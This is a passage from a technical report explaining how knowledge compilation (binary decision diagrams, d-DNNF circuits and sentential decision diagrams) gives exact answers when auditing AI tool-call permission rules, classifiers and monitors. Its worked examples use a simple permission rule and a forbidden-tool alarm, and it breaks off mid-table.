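# Knowledge compilation for auditing AI systems: exact queries on policies, classifiers and monitors

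## What an exact answer is and why it is hard to get

Knowledge compilation is a technique in artificial intelligence and theoretical computer science for answering hard questions about logical formulas. A program translates a formula once, sometimes using a lot of computation, into a diagram or circuit with a special structure. Many questions that would take impractically long to answer from the original formula can then be answered quickly, such as whether any input makes the formula true, how many inputs do, and whether two formulas agree on every input. The technique dates back to the 1990s, and its early uses included planning and fault diagnosis. Researchers have since applied it to trained machine-learning models and to the written rules that restrict what AI systems may do. Auditors can use it to get answers about such systems that cover every possible input.

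The formulas describe Boolean functions, which take a fixed number of true-or-false variables and return true or false. A function with n variables has 2ⁿ possible input settings. An exact answer is a statement about all 2ⁿ settings, with no sampling error or other margin of error.

### A permission rule for tool calls

An AI agent is typically a language model that acts by calling tools: it sends an email, deletes a file, queries a database. Suppose the agent's operator puts a rule between the agent and its tools, and the rule depends on four facts about each call:

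- A: a person approved the call
- R: the call is reversible
- E: the call sends data to an external address
- S: the data are sensitive

The rule permits a call if A holds, or if R holds and E and S do not both hold. In symbols, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

permit = A ∨ (R ∧ ¬(E ∧ S))

A satisfying assignment is a setting of all four variables that makes this formula true. One example is an unapproved, reversible call that sends harmless data outside. The rule would block the same call if the data were sensitive. The satisfying assignments are easy to count by hand. When A is true, the other three variables do not matter, which gives 8. When A is false, R must be true and E and S must not both be true, which gives 3 more. The rule therefore permits 11 of the 16 settings and blocks 5.

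Most solvers take input in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables or negated variables. In CNF the rule is (A ∨ R) ∧ (A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S).

An exact answer is exact only about the function. If the component that sets S labels a customer list as harmless, the rule lets the list out, and "11 of 16" is still correct. How often such components err is a separate, statistical question. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, makes the same point about programs in general: software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. Learned systems must meet a further condition. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) notes that logic can exactly capture the behavior of certain trained systems when their inputs and outputs are discrete. An auditor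 who first rounds a network's inputs to black and white pixels gets exact answers about the rounded network. A language model that draws its replies at random is not a Boolean function of its prompt.

### Tests, bounds and exact answers

With only 16 settings, we can simply check them all. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input is a proof when the number of inputs is finite. This is an exception to Edsger Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. But testing every input is only practical when there are few variables. A function of 24 variables has about 17 million settings, which a laptop can run through. At 60 variables, a machine that checks a billion settings a second needs 36 years, and at 100 variables it needs about 40 trillion years.

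Testers therefore sample inputs. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests hit at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula Butler and Finelli start from. If the system fails on 1 in 10 million inputs, the chance that a million tests find a failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%, so more than nine times in ten every test passes even though the fault is there.

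The same formula gives the number of tests a system must pass without a single failure for the result to be convincing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives this number as −ln(α)/p, where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. For a failure rate of 1 in 10 million at 95% confidence, that is about 30 million tests. The paper is about driving and assumes that human drivers cause roughly one fatal accident per 250 million kilometers. Even to show with 95% confidence that it matches them, a car would have to drive about 750 million kilometers without a death.

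Testing can establish modest levels of reliability. The safety protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 99% confidence in that figure takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. Flight software with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission would take far longer to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that the first failure would take, on average, more than a million years to appear on one test machine, and 114 years on 10,000 machines.

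Measuring a small failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the standard formula for the number of tests needed to estimate a rate within a chosen margin. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10 million to within half its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 154 million tests, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each one.

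Evaluation sets for language models are usually too small to reveal failures that are rare per query but frequent in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that these sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a 1-in-10-million failure happens about a hundred times daily. To estimate such risks, they measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, then extrapolate how the highest of those probabilities grows with more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases of misuse. These forecasts are useful for planning, but they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately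 need not follow it.

A proved bound covers all inputs but leaves a gap around the answer. The main example here is approximate counting programs, which return a number that lies, with high probability, within a chosen factor of the true count. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) describes a yearly competition that accepted approximate answers within a factor of 1.8 in its later rounds, so for a true count of 900, any answer from 500 to 1,620 was acceptable. That is accurate enough for an auditor who wants to know roughly how permissive a rule is, but not for comparing two versions of a rule that differ on one setting in a billion. One-sided bounds have a similar weakness. A proof that at most one setting in a million breaks a 40-variable rule still allows 1.1 million violations.

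An exact answer closes the gap but takes computing time, though not always more than an approximate one. *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) found that compilation-based counters did best on some sets of problems and approximate counters built on random hashing did best on others. In *Model Counting*, a report on a February 2026 research meeting, Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte (2026) say that exact methods have improved so much that they often outperform approximate ones.

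### How hard the questions are

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Most of the questions an auditor wants to ask fall into four of its classes, and the tool-call rule gives an example of each.

| Question about the rule | Problem | Class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a call that sends sensitive data to an external address ever pass? | Satisfiability | NP | Yes, in 2 settings, both with approval |
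| Does every irreversible call that passes have a person's approval? | Validity | coNP | Yes |
| How many settings pass? | Model counting | #P | 11 |
| Do more than half of the settings pass? | Majority | PP | Yes |

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a formula has at least one satisfying assignment. It is the standard problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Checking one setting of a thousand variables is easy, but finding one that satisfies the formula may be infeasible. Validity is the problem of deciding whether every setting satisfies the formula. It belongs to coNP, where a "no" can be checked quickly from a single counterexample but a "yes" may have no short proof. Auditors usually hope to show that nothing breaks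 a rule, which is a claim of the coNP kind.

Model counting, or #SAT, is the problem of counting satisfying assignments. In logic, a satisfying assignment is called a "model", a usage unrelated to machine-learning models. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that model counting is among the hardest of them. PP is the corresponding class of yes-or-no problems, and the majority question is its standard problem.

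A count answers the other three questions. Zero means the formula is unsatisfiable, 2ⁿ means it is valid, and anything above half of 2ⁿ is a majority. The answers to those questions don't generally give the count, and counting can be hard even when satisfiability is easy. Marquis and colleagues give the example of CNF formulas with at most two variables per clause. A fast algorithm decides whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment, but no fast algorithm is known for counting them. A theorem that Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 is stronger evidence that counting is hard. He showed that a single correct answer from a #P solver would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. This hierarchy begins with NP and coNP and goes on to questions such as "is there a configuration of this filter that blocks the attack whatever the attacker does?"

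When clauses share no variables, their counts can be multiplied. In Fichte and Hecher's example, (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d), each clause has 3 satisfying assignments out of 4, so the count is 3 × 3 = 9. Multiplying fails on the tool-call rule because both of its clauses contain A and so are not independent. The first clause is true in 3/4 of settings and the second in 7/8, but 3/4 × 7/8 × 16 is 10.5, which is not a whole number. Splitting on A gives the correct count of 11 (8 settings with approval, 3 without). However, a formula with hundreds of clauses that share variables may need many successive splits, and each split can double the work.

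Counting also extends to probabilities. Weighted model counting gives each variable one weight for being true and another for being false. The weight of a satisfying assignment is the product of its values' weights, and the answer is the sum of these products over all satisfying assignments. If a, b, c and d in Fichte and Hecher's example are true with probabilities 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the answer is 0.759, which is the probability that the formula holds if the four variables are independent. Independence would be a poor assumption for tool calls, since people presumably approve sensitive transfers less readily than harmless ones. Darwiche describes a standard method for dependent variables, which adds extra variables to represent the conditional probabilities so that the weighted count is still correct.

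These hardness results all concern the worst case, so they do not rule out solving formulas that arise in practice. Solvers now handle many large ones.

### One translation, many questions

Which questions about a formula are easy to answer depends largely on the formula's form. For example, a formula in CNF is valid exactly when every clause contains some variable together with its negation, which takes one pass to check, but deciding whether the same formula is satisfiable is hard. Knowledge compilation converts a formula into a form that makes the wanted questions easy to answer.

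*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first appeared in 2002) divides the work into an off-line phase, which translates the rule into a compiled form, and an on-line phase, which answers queries on that form. Nearly all the hard work is in the translation, which is done once and serves many quick queries. Suppose, for illustration, that compiling a rule takes an hour, a query on the compiled form takes a hundredth of a second, and a general solver takes 30 seconds per question without compiling. Compiling then saves time overall after about 120 questions. Darwiche and Marquis note that a single satisfiability test does not justify compiling.

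But auditors rarely have only one question. They can ask whether the tool-call rule guarantees that every permitted call is approved or reversible (it does), and whether it guarantees that every permitted call is approved or free of sensitive data (it does not, because an unapproved reversible call may handle sensitive data internally). They can set A to false and count the settings that still permit the call, which are 3 of the remaining 8. They can compare this month's rule with last month's and list the settings on which the two differ. Each answer tends to suggest another question, and with a hundred variables there are practically unlimited questions to ask. Compiling once and querying many times suits a system that stays fixed while people examine it. If the operator edits the rule or retrains the classifier every day, at least part of the compilation has to be repeated each time.

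Compilation can also fail outright. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect, no method can turn every formula into a compact structure that allows fast checks of which clauses follow from it. Darwiche and Marquis rely on this classical result. For a formula with no small compiled form, compilation may run out of memory before anyone can run a query. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) adds that, in practice, solvers that answer a question directly can be faster than compiling first.

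Several compiled forms lie between these extremes. Forms that answer more kinds of question quickly are usually larger, so Darwiche and Marquis advise listing the queries an application needs and then choosing the most compact form that supports them. The binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests the variables in a fixed order, supports every query they consider but tends to be larger than forms that support fewer.

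## Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flowchart for a Boolean function. Each decision node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for true and one for false. Every path ends at one of two terminal nodes, 1 for true and 0 for false. C. Y. Lee introduced such diagrams in 1959. The form in general use dates from 1986, when Randal Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* added the requirements that every path test the variables in the same order and that the diagram contain no redundant nodes. In this report, "BDD" means this reduced ordered form, which many papers call an OBDD or ROBDD.

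### Building the diagram for the tool-call rule

Suppose the diagram for the tool-call rule, A ∨ (R ∧ ¬(E ∧ S)), tests the variables in the order A (approved), R (reversible), E (external address), S (sensitive data). The most direct starting point is a full decision tree, with one node for A, two for R, four for E, eight for S and 16 leaves, one per setting. Two rules then shrink the tree without changing the function:

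- Merging: if two nodes test the same variable and their edges lead to the same places, keep one node and redirect the other's incoming edges to it. Leaves with the same label merge too.
- Elimination: if both edges of a node lead to the same place, the test makes no difference, so delete the node and redirect its incoming edges to that place.

Merging turns the 16 leaves into the two terminals. Next come the eight nodes that test S. Four of them lie where A is true, and both of their edges lead to 1. Two lie where A and R are both false, and both of their edges lead to 0. One lies where A is false, R is true and E is false, and both of its edges lead to 1. Elimination deletes all seven. The remaining S node handles unapproved, reversible calls to an external address, which are the only calls for which sensitivity matters. Elimination also deletes three of the four E nodes and one of the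 two R nodes, so four decision nodes are left:

| Node | If true, go to | If false, go to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (permit) | R |
| R | E | 0 (block) |
| E | S | 1 (permit) |
| S | 0 (block) | 1 (permit) |

More subtrees merge in the order E, S, A, R. The tree then has four nodes that test A, one for each setting of E and S. Unless E and S are both true, the rule reduces to A ∨ R, so three of the four subtrees are identical and merge into one. The finished diagram has five decision nodes, because it needs a second node testing A for the case where E and S are both true and only approval counts.

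### One function, one diagram

Bryant proved that for a given variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, and that any other diagram for the function in that order has more nodes. The proof is by induction on the number of variables that affect the function. If none do, the function is constant and its reduced diagram is a single terminal. Otherwise, let x be the first variable in the order that affects the function. Fixing x to false or to true gives two functions that depend on fewer variables, and by induction each has a unique reduced diagram. The root must test x. If it tested an earlier variable, both of its edges would lead to diagrams of the same function. In a reduced diagram these are the same node, so elimination would have deleted the root. The root and everything below it are therefore uniquely determined.

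This makes several hard questions easy to answer once the diagram has been built. A function is unsatisfiable exactly when its diagram is the single node 0, and valid exactly when it is the single node 1. Two formulas are equivalent exactly when their diagrams match, which a program can check by comparing them node by node from the root.

In practice the check is even faster. In 1990, Brace, Rudell and Bryant described a software package that avoids duplicate nodes by using a hash table called the "unique table". Before creating a node, the program looks up its variable and two destinations in the table and reuses any matching node. Equivalent functions therefore end up at the same memory address. Gan, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *XBDD* that testing equivalence then takes constant time, however large the diagrams are. The tool-call rule and its CNF version, (A ∨ R) ∧ (A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S), are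 written differently but produce the same four nodes.

Other queries are nearly as easy. In a reduced diagram every decision node has a path to 1, so a program can find a satisfying assignment by walking down from the root and avoiding the 0 terminal, with at most one step per variable. To fix a variable, the program redirects each edge that enters a node for that variable to the node's child for the chosen value. Setting A to false in the tool-call rule leaves the three nodes R, E and S. A single pass over the nodes counts the satisfying assignments.

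### Combining diagrams

A full decision tree for 60 variables would have more than 10¹⁸ leaves, so programs instead start from one-node diagrams for the single variables and combine them as the formula prescribes. The combining algorithm, which Bryant named Apply, takes the diagrams of two functions f and g and an operator such as AND, OR or exclusive OR, and produces the diagram of the combined function.

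Apply splits on one variable at a time. Here f₀ and f₁ are f with the variable x fixed to false and to true, and g₀ and g₁ are defined the same way for g. For any operator op, f op g equals f₀ op g₀ when x is false and f₁ op g₁ when x is true. Apply solves these two smaller problems and joins the results with a node for x, unless both results are the same node and no test of x is needed.

For example, the two clauses of the CNF version, A ∨ R and A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S, have diagrams with two and three decision nodes. To combine them with AND, the algorithm first splits on A. If A is true, both functions are 1, and so is the result. If A is false, the functions reduce to R and ¬E ∨ ¬S, and the algorithm splits on R, which is next in the order. If R is false, the first function is 0, so the result is 0 whatever the second is, and this branch stops. If R is true, the algorithm continues through E and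 S. The combined diagram is the four-node diagram above.

Without stored results, this recursion could take exponential time, since each call can make two more. The program therefore keeps a second table, which stores the result for every pair of nodes it has already combined. If f has 1,000 nodes and g has 500, there are only 500,000 pairs, so there are at most 500,000 distinct subproblems and the result has at most 500,000 nodes. The two clause diagrams have four and five nodes, counting terminals, which allows 20 pairs, and the algorithm reaches seven of them. In Bryant's experiments, 40% to 50% of lookups found a stored result, and each one avoided all the calls that would have followed. Bryant also gives pairs of functions whose OR needs half as many nodes as the product of the two sizes, so the product bound is close to the best possible.

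Apply can also be used to find what changes when somebody edits a rule. Suppose the operator bars unapproved calls from sending any data outside, sensitive or not, so that the new rule is A ∨ (R ∧ ¬E). The exclusive OR of the old and new rules is true exactly where they disagree. Its diagram has a single path to 1, so the edit changes the result only for unapproved, reversible calls that send non-sensitive data to an external address.

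### Why a long series of steps can explode

The product bound applies to one step. If a program combines 20 diagrams of ten nodes each, the bound after the last step is 10²⁰. Most real computations stay far below such bounds because reduction keeps removing nodes, but some cannot. A clause with k variables has a diagram with only k decision nodes, so any CNF formula is an AND of small diagrams. The finished diagram is the single node 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If the diagrams stayed small at every step for every formula, this procedure would solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which would prove P = NP. The intermediate diagrams can be enormous even when the final one is a single node.

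The same thing can happen when a program eliminates variables by checking whether at least one value of a variable makes the function true. Eliminating one variable takes an OR of two restricted diagrams, so the result is at most about the square of the original size. Eliminating many variables is NP-hard. Programs that compute which states a system can reach rely heavily on this operation.

A BDD grows in steps, one operation at a time. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, contrasts BDDs with formulas written as an OR of ANDs, where negation can make a compact formula exponentially longer, whereas negating a BDD only swaps its terminals. A program can therefore check the BDD's size after each operation and stop, or change the variable order, before memory runs out.

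### The effect of variable order

For the tool-call rule, a poor order costs one extra node. For other rules, the order decides whether the diagram fits in memory. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if an agent has used any forbidden tool. For each of n tools, the variable uᵢ means that the agent used tool i, and fᵢ means that tool i is forbidden:

alarm = (u₁ ∧ f₁) ∨ (u₂ ∧ f₂) ∨ … ∨ (uₙ ∧ fₙ)

If the order keeps each pair together (u₁, f₁, u₂, f₂, …), the diagram has 2n decision nodes. When both variables in a pair are true, the path goes to 1. Otherwise, the pair no longer matters and the path goes on to the next. If the order lists all the u variables before all the f variables, the diagram has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 decision nodes.

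| Tools (n) | Nodes, pairs together | Nodes, pairs split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 40 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 60 | 2,147,483,646 |

Bryant explains the difference by imagining a machine that reads the variables one at a time and stores only what it still needs. With the pairs together, it needs one bit for the current tool. With the pairs split, it must store the complete list of used tools until it reads the f variables, and there are 2ⁿ possible lists. In a BDD, each list leads to a different function of the f variables, so each needs its own node or terminal. Under the split order, the diagram also grows exponentially through repeated combination. Each pair alone has a two-node diagram, but as Apply adds one pair after another, the size goes from 2 to 6, 14, 30 and so on, more than doubling each time.

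Unfortunately, listing one table of tool uses and then one table of prohibitions produces the split order. Diagrams for binary addition are also sensitive to variable order. The diagram for each output bit of an adder grows linearly with the word length if the order alternates the bits of the two numbers, but exponentially if all the bits of one number come first.

In the 1980s, Bryant used BDDs with a good variable order to verify an arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that adds, subtracts and compares. The 64-bit version had 927 logic gates and 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible inputs. On a machine that ran about a million instructions per second, his program took 96 minutes to prove that the unit matched its specification on every input. The largest diagram had 2,897 nodes. He put the control inputs first and then alternated the bits of the two data words, which was the first order he tried.

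### Finding a good order

Programs can also search for an order. The best-known method, sifting, dates from 1993. It moves one variable through every position in the order, keeps the position that gives the smallest diagram, then repeats this with the next variable. Each step swaps two neighboring variables and changes only the nodes that test them. With two tools in the split order u₁, u₂, f₁, f₂, moving f₁ up by one place brings each pair together and cuts the diagram from six nodes to four. Packages can sift repeatedly while they build a diagram, and some computations finish only because of it. Sifting is slow on large diagrams, and it can get stuck at an order that cannot be improved by moving just one variable.

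In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) apply variable reordering to ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses five tables, each listing the recommended maneuver for nearly 90 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds and time. The researchers encoded each combination in 30 bits and built one BDD per recommendation. One table's diagram had 902,180 nodes when the bits followed the table's layout. Automatic reordering by CUDD, a widely used BDD package, cut it to 483,638. CUDD moved the most significant bits of distance, angles and speeds toward the front and the time bits to the end, which suggests that time has little influence on the recommendation.

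They could then check the tables with Apply. The AND of every pair of recommendations was 0, so no situation gets two answers, and the OR of all five was 1, so every situation gets one. Neural networks are the usual way to compress these tables, but they are less accurate. Boniol and colleagues tested five networks, which matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the situations that need no maneuver but only 57% to 70% of those that do.

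Sifting is a heuristic, and a fast method that always finds the best order is unlikely to exist. Bollig and Wegener proved in *Improving the variable ordering of OBDDs is NP-complete* (1996) that, even when a diagram has already been built, deciding whether another order would bring it under a given size is NP-complete. Sieling proved in *The Nonapproximability of OBDD Minimization* (1998) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a diagram within a constant factor of the smallest, however large the constant.

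An exact search for the best variable order is feasible for small functions. Friedman and Supowit's *Finding the Optimal Variable Ordering for Binary Decision Diagrams* (1986) gives an algorithm that takes on the order of n² · 3ⁿ steps for n variables. That is about 1.4 trillion steps for 20 variables, which a modern computer can manage, and about 2 × 10²² for 40, which is too many for an ordinary machine. A poor order makes the diagram bigger but never makes an answer wrong, so an auditor need not trust whoever chose the order.

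### Multiplication defeats every order

Some functions need exponentially large diagrams in every variable order, and the best-known example is integer multiplication. Bryant showed in 1986 that for any order of the input bits, at least one output bit of an n-bit multiplier needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) nodes. That result allowed the hard output bit to differ from one order to another. Bryant (1991), in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, proved that the middle output bit needs a diagram of exponential size in every order.

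Bollig explains the idea behind the proof in *Integer Multiplication and the Complexity of Binary Decision Diagrams*. If one of the two numbers is a constant with only two 1-bits, multiplying the other number, x, by it means adding two shifted copies of x. The multiplier therefore contains an adder that pairs each bit of x with another bit some distance away, and the choice of constant sets that distance. For any variable order, some distance splits many of the pairs, and the diagram grows as it did for the tools and prohibitions.

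For 64-bit numbers, the bound of 2^(n/8) is only 256 nodes, too few to be an obstacle. *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (Woelfel, 2000) raised it to about 2^(n/2)/96, which is about 45 million nodes at 64 bits. Bollig reports a later version that gives more than 70 million nodes at 64 bits and more than 3 × 10¹⁷ at 128. These bounds hold for every variable order. In the order that alternates the bits of the two numbers from least to most significant, which researchers believe is among the best, a 64-bit multiplier needs more than 1.6 × 10²¹ nodes. Lecture notes that share the title *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* with Bryant's survey give a measured size of 40,563,945 nodes for all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, and a growth factor of 2.86 for each added bit. At that rate, a 32-bit multiplier would need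 about 800 trillion nodes.

This matters for any system whose decisions depend on products of variable quantities. For example, a payment rule might block an order when quantity times unit price reaches a limit. If the limit is 2^(2n−1), the rule computes exactly the top bit of the product, and Bollig proves that this bit also needs a diagram of exponential size under every variable order. Her general lower bound, which grows as 2^(n/60), is too small at ordinary word lengths to show that such a rule is impractical to compile, but it does mean that no order will keep the diagram small as the numbers get longer. An operator can avoid the problem by computing the comparison in ordinary code and passing the rule only the result, as a single variable. This keeps the diagram small, but the exact answers no longer cover the arithmetic.

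Multiplying by a fixed number is easier. Woelfel showed that for any constant, the middle bit of the product has a diagram with at most 3 · 2^(n/2) nodes, which is 48 nodes for 8-bit inputs and 196,608 for 32-bit ones. A trained neural network's weights are fixed, so each product of an input and a weight is of this easier kind. But the network adds up many such products, and the sum depends on all the inputs at once.

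### Variants

Several variants change what a node, edge or terminal can represent. A multi-terminal BDD, also called an algebraic decision diagram, can have more than two terminals, with any values, including numbers such as costs or probabilities. A permission rule with the outcomes "permit", "block" and "ask a person" would need three terminals. *FeynmanDD* (2025) uses multi-terminal BDDs to analyze quantum circuits.

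Zero-suppressed diagrams, which Shin-ichi Minato introduced in 1993, replace the elimination rule with one that drops a node when its true edge leads to 0, so variables that are false take up no space. This suits collections of small sets drawn from many possible items, such as the few permissions each user holds out of thousands. One standard example stores 5,757 five-letter English words using 130 variables, one for each letter in each position. An ordinary BDD needs 46,189 nodes for this, and a zero-suppressed one needs 5,020.

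Most BDD packages also mark some edges to mean "negate the result", so that a function and its negation share all their nodes. XBDD, a package by Gan and colleagues, extends this to inputs by letting an edge carry a list of variables to flip, so that a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ b can share nodes. On standard benchmark circuits, XBDD's finished diagrams had up to 93% fewer nodes than CUDD's, and construction took from 24% less time to 41% more.

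## Circuits that can count: d-DNNF and sentential decision diagrams

A BDD tests one variable at a time in a fixed order. Researchers have developed looser forms that can take far less space and still allow exact counting. These are circuits of AND and OR gates, and they start from negation normal form (NNF), in which "not" applies only to single variables. A program can bring any Boolean circuit into this form in linear time by pushing negations down to the variables, so that ¬(E ∧ S) becomes ¬E ∨ ¬S. The tool-call rule in NNF is

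permit = A ∨ (R ∧ (¬E ∨ ¬S))

Every CNF formula is already in NNF, so NNF alone makes neither satisfiability nor counting easier. Darwiche and Marquis describe three further conditions on the gates: decomposability, determinism and smoothness.

### Three conditions on the gates

A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of every AND gate share no variables. The tool-call circuit above is decomposable because its only AND gate joins R to a part that contains only E and S. The CNF version is not decomposable, because both of its clauses contain A. A decomposable circuit in NNF is called a DNNF.

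Decomposability makes satisfiability easy to test. A program works from the leaves up and marks each gate as satisfiable or not. An OR gate is satisfiable if at least one input is. An AND gate is satisfiable if all its inputs are, because the inputs share no variables and their satisfying assignments can be combined into one. Without decomposability this reasoning fails on x ∧ ¬x, where each input is satisfiable but the AND is not. As *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024) explains, a program can test satisfiability in time linear in the size of the circuit. It can also list all satisfying assignments, and the time between one and the next is at most about the circuit's size times the number of variables.

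A program can also use a DNNF to check whether every permitted call satisfies a given clause. To test "approved or reversible", it sets A and R to false. The circuit simplifies to false, so no permitted call violates the clause. To test "approved or free of sensitive data", it sets A to false and S to true. This leaves R ∧ ¬E, which is satisfiable, so some permitted calls violate this clause.

Counting needs more than decomposability. The natural method multiplies counts at AND gates and adds them at OR gates, but this double-counts any setting that satisfies both inputs of an OR gate. On the tool-call circuit, A contributes 8 settings, and the other input contributes 2 (for the free choice of A) × 1 × (2 + 2) = 8. The total is 16 of 16, which would mean the rule permits everything.

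A circuit is deterministic if no two inputs of an OR gate are ever true together. The tool-call rule meets this condition when it is written as

permit = A ∨ (¬A ∧ R ∧ (¬E ∨ (E ∧ ¬S)))

A d-DNNF is an NNF circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic. It supports polynomial-time model counting and therefore a polynomial-time validity test, since a formula over n variables is valid exactly when it has 2^n models. Plain DNNFs have no polynomial-time validity test unless P = NP. This is because any OR of ANDs of literals is a DNNF once contradictory ANDs such as x ∧ ¬x are removed, and checking such formulas for validity is coNP-complete.

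A circuit is smooth if all inputs of each OR gate mention the same variables. The deterministic version of the rule is not smooth, because one input of its top OR gate mentions only A, while the other mentions all four variables. Counting that first input as one assignment would miss the eight ways to set R, E and S. A program can make a circuit smooth by adding a factor that is always true, such as (R ∨ ¬R), for each missing variable. This takes polynomial time and keeps the circuit decomposable and deterministic, so Darwiche and Marquis rank smooth and ordinary d-DNNFs as equally compact.

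Decomposability is the only one of the three properties that makes any queries easy by itself. Darwiche and Marquis considered eight kinds of query and found that neither determinism alone nor smoothness alone makes any of them easy. Decomposability is also hard to achieve. Compilers usually do it by splitting on the variables that different parts of a formula share, such as A in this example.

Anyone who receives a circuit can check decomposability by listing the variables below each AND gate. Determinism is harder to check. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that deciding whether a given OR gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete. Most compilers avoid this difficulty by producing a decision-DNNF, in which every OR gate has the form "if x then f, else g", or (x ∧ f) ∨ (¬x ∧ g). Its two inputs can never both be true, because one requires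 x and the other requires ¬x. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) notes that converting a decision-DNNF to a d-DNNF takes linear time. The deterministic tool-call circuit is already a decision-DNNF. It permits the call if A is true, and otherwise requires both R and "if E then ¬S, else permit". A BDD consists only of such branches, whereas a decision-DNNF can also have AND gates that join parts with no variables in common, as this one does with R and the branch on E.

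### Counting the permitted calls

The same pass through the smooth d-DNNF gives counts or probabilities, depending on the numbers at the leaves. For a count, every variable or negated variable gets the value 1, and for a probability, each gets the probability that it is true. Suppose a person has approved 10% of calls (P(A) = 0.1), 80% are reversible (P(R) = 0.8), 30% send data to an external address (P(E) = 0.3) and 20% involve sensitive data (P(S) = 0.2). Suppose also that these four properties are independent.

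| Part of the circuit | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ¬E, with S free | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| E ∧ ¬S | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Either of these | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94 |
| ¬A and R and either of these | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.6768 |
| A, with R, E and S free | 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Whole rule | 8 + 3 = 11 | 0.1 + 0.6768 = 0.7768 |

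The rule permits 11 of the 16 settings (about 69%) but almost 78% of calls, because reversible calls are common. A free variable doubles the count but leaves the probability unchanged, so a program that computes only probabilities can skip smoothing. The pass takes roughly one addition or multiplication per connection in the circuit.

Other queries need only small changes to the leaves. With E and S fixed to true, the circuit reduces to A, so permitted transfers of sensitive data to external addresses make up 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6% of all calls. A person has approved 0.1 / 0.7768, or about 13%, of the calls that pass. An auditor might find this second figure more informative than the overall rate, because the other 87% depend entirely on the rule and on the components that set R, E and S.

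### Variable trees

Although d-DNNFs are good for counting, a program cannot efficiently combine two of them with AND unless P = NP. The two circuits may split the same variables differently. For example, an AND gate in one may separate a and b from c and d, while an AND gate in the other separates a and c from b and d.

Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2008), in *New Compilation Languages Based on Structured Decomposability*, solved this by making all AND gates follow the same variable tree, or vtree, a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. Each AND gate must match a node of the tree, with one input using only variables from that node's left branch and the other using only variables from its right branch. A d-DNNF that follows such a tree is called a structured d-DNNF. If two circuits follow the same tree, a program can combine them piece by piece and store the results for pairs it has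 already handled, much as Apply does for BDDs. This takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes.

Counting also provides an equivalence test, because two functions are the same exactly when each has as many satisfying assignments as their AND. The tool-call rule permits 11 settings, while the stricter version from the previous section, A ∨ (R ∧ ¬E), permits 10, so the two differ. Their AND also permits 10, which proves that the stricter version permits nothing that the original blocked.

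### Sentential decision diagrams

Adnan Darwiche introduced the sentential decision diagram (SDD) in 2011. An SDD also follows a variable tree, but it restricts the OR gates further. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026) describes the central idea as branching on several variables at once, whereas a BDD branches on one at a time.

Suppose the variable tree for the tool-call rule has A and R on the left and E and S on the right. The top node of the SDD then consists of three pairs:

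| Condition on A and R | Requirement on E and S | Permitted settings |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| ¬A ∧ R | ¬E ∨ ¬S | 1 × 3 = 3 |
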